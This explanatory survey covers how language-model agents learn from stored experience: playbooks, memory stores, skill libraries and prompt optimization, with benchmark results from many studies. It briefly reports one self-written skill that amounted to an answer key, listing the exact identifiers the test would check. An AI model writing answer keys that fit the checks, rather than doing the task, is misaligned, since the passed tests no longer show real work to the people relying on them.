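Labels made little difference on AppWorld, where failed code already reveals many mistakes, but they were essential on FiNER. Without them, ACE gained only 0.4 points there when it built its playbook before the test and lost 3.4 points when it learned during the test. A wrong category probably produces no error message, so the reflector has to guess which answers were right. Formula fits this pattern less well, because ACE did well there without labels and, during the test, slightly better than with them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the method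 depends critically on the quality of its feedback.

On AppWorld, limiting ACE to one pass through the training tasks lowered its score from 59.4 to 56.8, and also removing the separate reflector lowered it to 55.1. This reduced version still achieved 12.7 of the full method's 17.0-point gain, so accumulating separate entries seems to matter more than the division of labour.

Building ACE's AppWorld playbook took 357 attempts and about 2.6 hours, compared with 1,434 attempts and 15 hours for GEPA. A long playbook adds tokens to every later task, but in a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the provider's cache, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks don't need a long playbook. HotPotQA questions, for example, often benefit more from brief instructions on how to find and combine evidence.

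### Other ways to write lessons

ACE is one of several methods that turn past attempts into text for new tasks. ExpeL, an early example from 2024, combines general insights from past attempts with complete attempts that the agent retrieves as examples.

Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a store of strategies and code snippets, which a language model updates after each task. It doesn't need to be given correct answers (labels), but it did much better when it had good feedback. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests, it raised the AppWorld average by 9.5 points without labels. Its average on the two financial benchmarks rose by 2.7 points with labels and fell by 3.7 without them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues developed a rival method, ACE, but not all their results favour it. On one of the four AppWorld measures, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 58.9 and ACE scored 53.6, even though ACE had a head start.

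*ReasoningBank* (2025) stores general strategies drawn from both successes and failures, and combines this store with several attempts at a task. Comparing varied attempts shows what worked and what did not, and the stored strategies guide later attempts toward more promising approaches. The paper reports consistent improvements and less redundant exploration, but independent results are mixed. Song, Wu and colleagues found that the method eventually did harm over a long sequence of software tasks. In the *Learn2Play Bench* games, scores with ReasoningBank rose over successive episodes with two models but not with a third.

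*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) centers on comparing attempts. It adapts GRPO, a common way to train a language model's weights. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives an "advantage" that measures how good it is relative to the others. If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, the successful answers are 0.5 above the average and the failures are 0.5 below it. Training then makes the better answers more likely.

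In the training-free version, the model compares its answers in words. It writes down what distinguished the better ones, and this text updates a store of experience, E. It then produces the next group of answers with the store in its context:

π_θ(o | q, E)

This is the probability of output o given question q and store E. The weights θ stay fixed, so only changes to E can improve the answers.

With a group of attempts, the model can look for a step that the successes share and the failures lack, which a single failed attempt can't reveal. The step's link to success may still be a coincidence, especially in a small group, and one misleading comparison can lead the model to add a false rule to the store.

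### Learning which memories are useful

Most stores retrieve the entries that resemble the current task. MemRL, the experience bank mentioned at the start of this section, also learns which entries have been useful. Each entry contains a representation of the original task, a summary of the attempt and an estimated value, Q. The system first selects entries from similar tasks and then ranks them by

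score = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q,

with both quantities converted to a common scale. A λ of 0.5, which gives them equal weight, worked best. After the attempt, the system adjusts the value of each entry that was in the context:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, which sets how far Q moves towards the latest reward. For example, with α = 0.3, an entry with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65 after a reward of 1. If its next reward is 0, it falls to 0.455.

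Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given task and entry, Q converges on average to the expected reward if the model and the mix of tasks stay fixed. Each update multiplies the error in this average by 1 − α, so with α = 0.3 about 17% of the initial error remains after five updates. Individual values of Q keep fluctuating, with a variance of up to α/(2 − α) times that of the rewards, or about 18% when α = 0.3.

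The rule is weak at credit assignment. All the entries in the context receive the same reward, so a useless entry gains value when it appears alongside a good one, as the team acknowledges. They also report that success rates rose from 21.5% for entries with the lowest values to 88.1% for those with the highest. Some of this correlation is automatic, since Q is a running average of past rewards, and an entry retrieved mainly for easy tasks will have a high value. About 12% of the entries in the highest group came from failed attempts, which suggests that a near miss can contain a useful lesson.

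Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested MemRL on five benchmarks, with a model chosen separately for each. On the tenth pass, MemRL solved 77.2% of tasks on average, compared with 73.6% for MemP, the strongest rival, and 63.1% without memory. Plain retries are a more demanding baseline. Ten independent attempts solved 74.3% of tasks at least once, more than three of the four rival memory methods but less than MemRL, which solved 79.8%.

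To test transfer, the team froze the store and gave the agent unseen tasks from four of the sets. The average success rate was 70.9% without memory, 76.5% with retrieval by similarity and 79.4% with MemRL. Retrieval by similarity alone therefore accounted for about two-thirds of MemRL's gain. MemRL raised success from 83.6% to 97.9% in ALFWorld but only from 48.5% to 50.8% in programming.

### Changing the probabilities of actions

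*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses stored experience to change the agent's choices directly. Its method, JitRL, saves each step of an episode as a state, an action and a return. A language model reads the finished episode and scores every step, and each step's return is the discounted sum of the scores from that step onwards.

When the agent reaches a new state s, JitRL retrieves steps from similar states and estimates the advantage of each possible action a:

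A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the average return of the retrieved steps, and Q is the average for the steps where the agent took action a. Suppose four retrieved steps have returns of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and the agent clicked "Marketing" in the first two. V is 1 and Q for "Marketing" is 2.5, so the advantage is +1.5. For actions with no record, JitRL sometimes assumes a high value so that the agent will explore them.

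JitRL then changes the logits, the numbers that a language model converts into probabilities:

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · A(s, a)

The constant β sets the strength of the change. Li, Lin and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between raising the expected advantage and staying close to the original model's probabilities.

In one of the team's examples, an agent was looking for customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model initially gave "Catalog" a logit of 0.90 and "Marketing" a logit of 0.70. Past experience changed these to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only two options, the probability of choosing "Marketing", where the reviews are, would rise from 45% to 73%.

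On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted each task five times. On the fifth attempt, it succeeded on 51.4% of tasks with JitRL, 43.0% with full transcripts, 42.1% with Reflexion and 36.3% without memory. In another experiment, the agent could retrieve only memories of other tasks. Compared with no memory, JitRL then raised success from 36.4% to 55.0% on a discussion forum and from 23.4% to 37.0% on a shopping site, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on GitLab, a site for software projects.

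Li, Lin and colleagues also put the same retrieved memories into the prompt without changing the logits. This separates the value of the memories from the way the agent uses them:

| Site | No memory (%) | Memories in the prompt (%) | Memories change the logits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop administration | 39.5 | 48.4 | 52.3 |
| Discussion forum | 39.6 | 54.6 | 57.6 |

Most of the gain came from having the memories, and changing the logits added another three to four points. JitRL can choose only among actions that the model proposes or the store contains. If the language model scores the steps wrongly, the method will make bad actions more likely.

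### Interference between kinds of task

When different kinds of tasks share one store, lessons from one kind can harm performance on another. For example, a shortcut for summarizing conversations may distract an agent that has to use tools. *RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the store into branches. A language model labels each new task by its function and subject, such as completing a code snippet that uses NumPy arrays. The system then chooses a matching branch or creates one.

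Each branch contains successful examples, if-then rules and common mistakes. A checking program scores every answer, and only those that score high enough become examples. The agent can retrieve examples and rules from other branches, but not mistakes, because a warning from one kind of task may be wrong for another.

Goel and colleagues compared RIZZ with ACE and A-Mem, which stores experience as a network of linked notes. All the methods used Claude Haiku 4.5. The scores below are average rewards or success rates, in percent.

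| Benchmark | No memory | A-Mem | ACE | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench: streams of tasks with feedback | 60.1 | 62.3 | 17.2 | 63.4 |
| TRACE: different kinds of task in sequence | 63.7 | 63.0 | 4.7 | 70.6 |
| LongMemEval-S: recall of past conversations | 20.2 | 32.2 | 8.2 | 48.4 |
| τ-Bench: customer service with tools | 35.2 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

ACE's playbook grew beyond 130,000 tokens on StreamBench, and on TRACE it eventually exceeded the model's 200,000-token context window, which caused long tasks to fail. ACE's very low scores are therefore not evidence of interference. RIZZ limited each prompt to 64,000 tokens. ACE's design allows it to prune the playbook when the window is full, and a version with a similar limit would have been a fairer comparison. On τ-Bench, where ACE's scores did not collapse, RIZZ led by only three points.

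On TRACE, RIZZ separated kinds of task without being given their names. It created 48 branches, none of which mixed tasks from different parts of the benchmark. The largest gain, 16.4 points, was on judging the stance of Chinese texts, where all 800 examples went to one branch. But RIZZ also differs from the methods it was compared with in how it checks answers and limits the prompt, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from splitting the store.

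Developers can also decide in advance what to carry over to a new task. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that runs experiments on recommendation models and keeps a separate playbook for each type of model. The playbooks record commands that worked and "dead ends", which are past errors with their causes and fixes. For a new type of model, the system reuses the structure of an existing playbook but fills it with new content. An agent then starts with a list of what it needs to find out, without instructions that may be wrong for the new model.

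### Testing stores on unfamiliar games

Many of these benchmarks use familiar websites, programming languages or household objects, so an agent may improve only because the store helps the model recall something it already knew. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues wrote 20 text games with new and sometimes counterintuitive rules. In one, the player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, but has to discover the rules from the results of its actions.

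Ten games are the same in every episode, so the agent can memorize a map or recipe. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change but the underlying rules do not. In *Poisoner*, for example, the agent chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. Five hard games run for ten episodes and the rest for five. The team repeated each series three times, starting with an empty store.

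The experiments tested six methods with three models. The baseline retains nothing between episodes, while another method keeps full transcripts. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts routines from successful episodes, and EvoTest rewrites the agent's prompt and a program that tracks the state of the game. The other two are Reflexion and ReasoningBank. In the table, the first number is the average score, where 100 is a reference score for strong play. The second is the gain, which is the average of the last two or three episodes minus that of the first two or three.

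| Method | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.9 / +0.3 | 36.6 / −5.1 | 30.5 / −0.1 |
| Full transcripts | 48.0 / +16.9 | 48.2 / +11.4 | 37.3 / +5.9 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 / +14.8 | 48.8 / +11.6 | 34.4 / +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 / +8.3 | 45.3 / +12.3 | 32.5 / −0.4 |
| AWM | 37.0 / +4.8 | 37.8 / +0.7 | 28.9 / −2.9 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 / +1.8 | 51.3 / +9.4 | 31.8 / +7.4 |

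Full transcripts had the highest average score and gain across the three models. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest that transcripts preserve the evidence an agent needs to correct a mistaken conclusion, whereas a distilled lesson can remain after the evidence for it is gone, as in the gem game. They don't claim that their examples prove this. Opus 5 had a "gain" of −5.1 without memory, which can only reflect chance or changes in how hard the episodes were, so small differences in gain mean little. By that standard, its gains with full transcripts, Reflexion and ReasoningBank were about equal.

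The short series also give an advantage to full transcripts, because five or ten episodes of a text game often fit in a modern context window. Transcripts of hundreds of varied tasks may not fit, and the agent then has to discard, select or condense some of its experience.

For the ten games with changing instances, the team ran a control in which the same instance appeared in every episode. They measured the learning slope, the average number of points gained per episode, over ten episodes with Opus 5:

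| Method | Same instance | Changing instances |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| Full transcripts | 3.76 | 2.88 |
| Reflexion | 3.33 | 2.70 |
| ReasoningBank | 2.48 | 2.09 |
| AWM | −0.11 | 0.26 |
| EvoTest | 1.92 | 1.07 |

Full transcripts still produced the fastest learning when the instances changed. ReasoningBank kept a larger share of its slope (84%, compared with 77% for full transcripts), as one would expect if general lessons transfer better than raw records. However, it started from a lower slope, and the difference between the shares is small.

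Results also depended on the model. Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested models in OpenCode, a coding-agent program that lets models use files and run calculations during play. When the instances changed, Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23. In *Poisoner*, Opus 5 worked out a combination of five features that the king accepted, and it repeatedly scored 100 on new menus. In one run, GPT-5 Mini chose the top dish on the menu for every banquet in three of the five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position.

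With Opus 5, OpenCode beat all six methods, with an average score of 53.8 and a gain of 21.3. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, averaged 62.3 with the same model, a gain of 27.1. Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute OpenCode's advantage to its flexibility, which lets the model decide when to review earlier feedback or check a plan. But GPT-5 Mini averaged only 22.3 in OpenCode, compared with 30.5 without any memory in the simpler setup.

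## Skill libraries

A skill is a procedure that the agent can call, whereas a playbook entry is advice that the agent has to work out how to apply to each new task. In Dark Room, "search the room one block at a time" is a playbook entry, while a program `sweep(block)` that produces the 20 moves for any block is a skill. The agent can test such a program before storing it and can use it in larger programs.

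### Voyager

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues describe an agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Players of this video game gather materials and make tools, and better tools give them access to rarer materials. The game sets no goal, so the agent also had to choose its own tasks. It worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposed the next task. Its prompt contained the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible, the agent's current state, and the tasks it had completed or failed.
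2. GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript program for the task, with the five most relevant stored skills in its context.
3. The program ran in the game. Messages from the game, such as a shortage of seven iron ingots, and errors from the code interpreter went into the prompt for the next version. In one case, GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden axe after the error.
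4. A second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the agent had completed the task and, if not, suggested what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.
5. A program that passed the check entered the library. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of it, which the system converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For later tasks, the system retrieved the programs whose descriptions best matched a rough plan and the latest feedback.

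In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals. Reflexion never made one. But the team had to adapt the other agents from text tasks, and those agents lacked Voyager's method of choosing tasks. Voyager found 93% fewer items when its tasks were random, and 73% fewer when its self-check was removed.

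The library made less difference, at least early on. The table shows the average number of rounds, over three runs, that the agent needed to make its first tool of each kind.

| First tool | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run only) | never |

The differences up to iron are within the variation between runs. Later, the agent without a library tended to stop making progress, which Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute to its inability to build new skills on old ones.

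Voyager also tested whether the skills were useful after a reset. The agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and had three attempts at each of four new tasks, such as making a compass. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without it, the agent succeeded in 11 and needed 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mainly saved time. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. These results come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and are poor evidence of how much a current model would gain.

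### How skills and faults build up

Skills compound because a later one can call an earlier one. Suppose a Dark Room agent has stored `sweep(block)`. It can then write `find()`, which sweeps the four blocks in successive episodes until it finds the goal. If a new task has a hidden key and a hidden door, a third skill only needs to call `find()` twice, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to search again.

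Now suppose `sweep` stops one step early and misses the last of the 20 cells in each block. A test with the goal in a random cell of the block succeeds 95% of the time, so the program will probably pass and enter the library. `find()` inherits the fault and misses 5% of goals. The third skill needs two successful searches, so it fails in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of cases. The third program has no mistake of its own, so an agent that inspects only that program won't find the cause. However, fixing `sweep` corrects all three skills.

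Voyager's self-check could catch some such faults, but it relied on a model's judgement of one successful run. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the check sometimes erred, for example by not recognizing spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Such an error leads Voyager to reject a good program. If the check instead accepted a faulty program, Voyager would store it for later programs to call.

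### Workflows for web agents

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser kind of procedure, called a workflow, for tasks on websites. A workflow has a description and a series of steps, each giving the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and an action. Placeholders replace specific details, so an order for dry cat food can produce a workflow for finding any product. The agent works through a stream of tasks, and a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. Attempts judged successful become new workflows in the agent's context.

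With GPT-4, this method (AWM) succeeded on 35.5% of tasks on the simulated websites of WebArena. A comparable agent without workflows succeeded on 15.0%, or 23.5% when it also received the pages' HTML code. An agent with 14 workflows that experts wrote for the benchmark reached 33.0%. Because WebArena generates groups of similar tasks from templates, a second test used only one task from each group. AWM still did better, succeeding on 33.2% of these tasks compared with 20.5% for the agent without workflows.

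Workflows can also build on each other. On a map site, the agent learned to find a place by name and later extended this into a workflow for getting the place's zip code. The longer workflow repeats the search steps instead of calling the shorter one, so correcting the shorter one would not correct the longer one. The judge sometimes accepts a failed attempt, which leads to a faulty workflow, and Wang, Mao and colleagues note that faulty workflows can lower performance. Such workflows may contribute to the decline that Song, Wu and colleagues later observed when AWM ran through a long sequence of software tasks.

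In another experiment, the team turned workflows into functions that the agent could call, such as one for logging in. On Mind2Web, a second web benchmark, agents called them in only 18.5% of tasks. The share of correct steps rose from 45.1% to 46.4%, but the share of tasks with every step correct did not improve. These functions run a fixed sequence of actions, which can fail when the page changes partway through. For example, a flight-booking site may respond to "New York" with a list of airports, and the function can't react to it.

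Skills stored as code are easier to test and combine, but text is more flexible. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compared how well the two transfer between tasks. When agents stored skills for whole tasks, text skills lowered success by 1.2 points compared with no memory, and code skills lowered it by 4.1. When agents stored skills for parts of tasks, text skills raised success by 1.9 points and code skills by 0.5.

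### Skills as instruction files

Current coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, can use Agent Skills, a format combining text and code that Anthropic introduced in 2025. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder with a required file, SKILL.md, which opens with the skill's name and a one-line description, followed by instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent uses the descriptions to decide which skills are relevant and then loads only those skills' full instructions, so a large library takes up little of the context window.

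Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates. Of the 767,430 they could download, 59.9% contained only a SKILL.md file. Many of these skills therefore have no separate program to run and differ from playbook entries mainly in that the agent loads them on demand.

### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* tests whether such skills help. It has 87 tasks from eight fields, and a program checks every result. Human-curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and an agent program. One skill contains the name of the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses to estimate flood risk and instructions for fitting it. Success on the corresponding task rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

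The average gain is probably larger than users would see in practice, because the team chose high-quality skills and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. Long documentation helped much less than short, focused instructions, and the skills lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks.

For three of the combinations, Li, Liu and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. The agent read the task and wrote the skills in one session, then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills.

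| Agent | No skills (%) | Self-written (%) | Curated by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agent was instructed not to solve the task in the first session, so it wrote skills without trying them out. This setup fails the second condition for a single learning process because the stored skills don't depend on the result of an earlier attempt. Voyager, by contrast, stored a program only after it had worked in the game.

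Li, Liu and colleagues examined a small selection of logs to explain the poor results. In 10 of 12 logs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. That explains why the skills did not help, but not why agents succeeded less often than they did without skills. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and on one task the agent spent so long on the writing that it never delivered a solution.

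Another self-written skill stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs examined, the agent used the script and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The team later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so the task may have been ambiguous. Even so, the agent in the second session adopted an assumption from the first without checking it. The clearest success among the self-written skills was closer to an answer key, because it listed the exact components to repair and the identifiers that the test would check.

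Self-written skills lower an agent's success rate by different amounts in different experiments. *SoK* (2026), a survey that used earlier *SkillsBench* results, reports an average drop of only 1.3 points. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent succeeded on 42.9% of the benchmark with self-written skills and 45.5% without any.

Automatic revision can produce better skills. *Skill∞* starts with a generic skill and optimizes it, reaching 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills curated by people. This is the developers' own result, and human-written skills are not an upper limit on quality. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that some of the human-written skills in *SkillsBench* explained things that agents could already do, such as running a script they could read for themselves.

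*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) suggests that the gain comes from revision. Its method records which of a skill's instructions the agent followed, and the agent uses this record to rewrite the skill. GPT-5.5 revised skills this way for 52 tasks it had initially failed. With the revised skills, Opus 4.8 solved 17 of these tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18, compared with nine each when they used their own first drafts. Both models did worse with those drafts than with no skill.

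Revision without feedback had the opposite effect in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026). GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol each rewrote skills for 30 rounds, and the final versions scored 6.0 points lower on average than the originals. Performance fell whether a model used its own rewrites or the other model's. Together, these results resemble those on self-correction, where models revised most reliably when they had outside evidence of what was wrong.

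A skill can also fail because the agent applies it in the wrong situation. In one case from *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, the generated skills left out the conditions that limited when a rule applied. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 48.4% to between 39.8% and 45.7%, depending on how the agent had produced the skills. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested 31 public skills on 1,000 web development tasks. Most of the harm occurred on easy early tasks, and a skill's ranking with one model only weakly predicted its ranking with another.

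Choosing the right skill gets harder as a library grows. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents did best on *SkillsBench* tasks when they were told to load the curated skills. Performance dropped substantially when they had to decide for themselves, and again when the library also contained distracting skills.

### Growing a skill bank during training

The methods so far keep the model's weights fixed. *STRIDE* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, grows a store of skills while reinforcement learning changes the weights. Each skill is a text entry, either a strategy for a whole type of task or a tactic for a local problem, such as not finding an object in any of the likely places. The agent's context always includes the chosen strategies but only the titles of the tactics. The agent can use a turn to load a tactic in full.

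After each batch of training episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares failed and successful attempts at the same task and writes new tactics for the points where they diverged. It also rates whether each retrieval was useful, and these ratings become part of the reward that trains the weights. The system removes tactics that the agent rarely uses or that keep failing.

On ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, Qwen3-8B reached a success rate of 94.9% with STRIDE and 81.1% with ordinary GRPO training. Since the weights and the skill bank changed together, these figures can't show how much each contributed. Hong and colleagues therefore took the final trained model and tested it with the bank as it had stood at three points in training:

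| Skill bank from | Success of the final model (%) |
|---|---|
| Step 50 | 93.4 |
| Step 100 | 93.8 |
| Step 150 | 94.9 |

They conclude that the final model can make better use of the later banks, but that the test doesn't show whether those banks are better independently of this model. The model had trained alongside the later banks and may have adapted to their particular entries. Testing all three banks with a model that had trained with none of them would help separate these explanations. The effect is also small, since all the system's changes to the bank after step 50 together raised the final model's score by only 1.5 points.

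Training taught the model to use the stored strategies, but it still depended heavily on them. When Hong and colleagues removed the tactics from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, its success rate fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. Without the strategies it fell to 72.9%, slightly below the 75.3% that the same model reached with GRPO and no skill bank.

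## Prompt optimization from language-model feedback

Playbooks and skill libraries add text to an agent's instructions. Prompt optimization rewrites the instructions themselves and makes different versions compete, whereas ACE edits one playbook that has no rivals. Training changes the text of the prompt instead of the model's weights. The optimizer in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) works in a typical way:

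1. It runs the current prompt on a set of training tasks and collects the failures.
2. It gives the prompt and the failures to a language model, which writes several revised prompts.
3. It scores the revised prompts on separate validation tasks and keeps the best.
4. After a few rounds, it scores the final prompt on test tasks that played no part in the search.

Many optimizers also ask the model for a written criticism of the failures before it revises anything.

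### How far the likeness to gradient training goes

Each step has a rough counterpart in ordinary training:

| Prompt optimization | Gradient training |
|---|---|
| The text of the prompt | The weights |
| Answers to a batch of tasks | The forward pass |
| A score, or a text comparing each answer with the correct one | The loss, a number that measures the error |
| A written criticism | The gradient |
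| A rewritten prompt | A small change to the weights |
| Scoring candidates on validation tasks | Choosing among saved versions of the network |

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, spell out the analogy. Gradient training changes the weights θ according to

θ′ = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ,

where L is the loss and α sets the size of the step. Since the weights affect the loss through the answer ŷ, the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

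∂L/∂θ = ∂ŷ/∂θ · ∂L/∂ŷ

In the text version, θ is the prompt. The program asks a language model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, and then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. Finally, it asks the model to write the new prompt.

The step size α has no clear counterpart in prompt optimization, because a rewrite can change one word or the whole prompt. A true gradient is computed from the network's equations, so a small enough step will normally lower the loss on the batch used to compute it. A language model's criticism may be wrong, and acting on it can make the prompt worse. Many prompt optimizers therefore test a revision before adopting it, while plain gradient descent applies each update immediately.

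Melcer and colleagues tested the analogy between criticism and gradients with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three benchmarks when the program marked the model's work against a deliberately wrong answer key. If criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should have pushed the prompt in the wrong direction. Removing the key did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles. Three requests that followed the chain rule beat a single request for a better prompt in only one of six comparisons.

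Melcer and colleagues think optimization mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to avoid a length limit, and rarely a lesson from a particular question. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that false scores did little harm when a model wrote programs from its earlier attempts. But these tests could reliably detect only large effects, so a wrong answer key may still do some harm. On two of the three benchmarks, feedback also led to better prompts than asking the model to improve the prompt without any data.

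### OPRO and TextGrad

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes OPRO as repeatedly proposing better prompts based on the scores of earlier ones. Song and colleagues use a similar loop with answers instead of prompts. A score measures how well a prompt did but doesn't show why.

ProTeGi (2023) added written criticisms of failures, termed "gradients". TextGrad extends this to systems that call a language model several times, so a fault in the final answer can lead to advice for the prompt of an earlier step. It is modeled on the software that computes gradients for neural networks and includes a version of momentum, which makes each update depend partly on previous ones. However, it always revises the best-scoring prompt so far, so the search can get stuck.

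### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written criticism with an evolutionary search that keeps several lines of descent alive. GEPA, short for "Genetic-Pareto", can optimize a system with several modules, each of which calls a language model with its own prompt. A question-answering system might use one module to write search queries and another to summarize the results. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the system, and a rollout is one run of the system on one task, with its score. GEPA starts with a single candidate and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

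1. It selects a candidate from the pool.
2. It runs the candidate on a few training tasks (three in the experiments) and records each module's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
3. A feedback function returns a score and a text for each run. The text may contain a compiler's error message, for example, or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
4. A language model reads these records and rewrites the prompt of one module. The modules take turns.
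5. The new candidate attempts the same few tasks. GEPA discards it unless it scores higher than its parent.
6. If the new candidate passes, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

GEPA finally returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

In the HotpotQA system, the module that writes the second search query started with a one-line prompt that only named its inputs and output. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 mini notes that the first search often covers just one part of the question and instructs the module to search for the missing part. It includes an example in which the first document has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should ask for the population of the Madeira archipelago. This task-specific guidance goes beyond general formatting advice and resembles a playbook entry.

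An optional merge step looks for two candidates that share an ancestor but have changed different modules. If one has a better query writer and the other a better summarizer, the merged candidate gets both. When both candidates have changed the same module, the merge step uses the higher-scoring candidate's version.

### One round by hand

The selection in step 1 is the "Pareto" part of the method. Suppose the pool contains three candidates with these scores on four validation tasks:

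| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

A search that keeps only the candidate with the highest average score retains A. A search that keeps the top two also retains B, which adds nothing because B doesn't score higher than A on any task. Both searches discard C, the only candidate that can do task 4.

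GEPA instead finds the best score on each task. A leads on tasks 1 and 3, A and B tie on task 2, and C leads on task 4. GEPA then removes B because A dominates it, scoring at least as well on every task and better on some. A now leads on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA selects A with 75% probability and C with 25%. A single prompt that combined the strengths of A and C would average 0.90, compared with a limit of 0.70 for A and B.

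Suppose GEPA selects C, the candidate with the lowest average, and a language model rewrites it after reading its failures. The new candidate, D, beats C on the small training batch and then scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 on the validation tasks. Its average of 0.80 is now the highest in the pool. D also dominates C, so the next round selects either A, which leads or ties for the lead on three tasks, with 60% probability, or D, which ties for the lead on two, with 40% probability.

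A search that kept only A might have found another way to do task 4, so the benefit of per-task selection depends on the tasks. Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. Per-task selection reached an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the search always revised the best candidate and 54.0 when it kept the best four. The score without optimization was 48.8.

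### Comparison with GRPO and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trains the model's weights, and with MIPROv2, which optimizes instructions together with worked examples. MIPROv2 generates several versions of each and uses a statistical model of past scores to choose which combinations to try. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
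|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

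GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark. GEPA scored about six points higher on average, but on AIME GRPO's gain was more than twice GEPA's.

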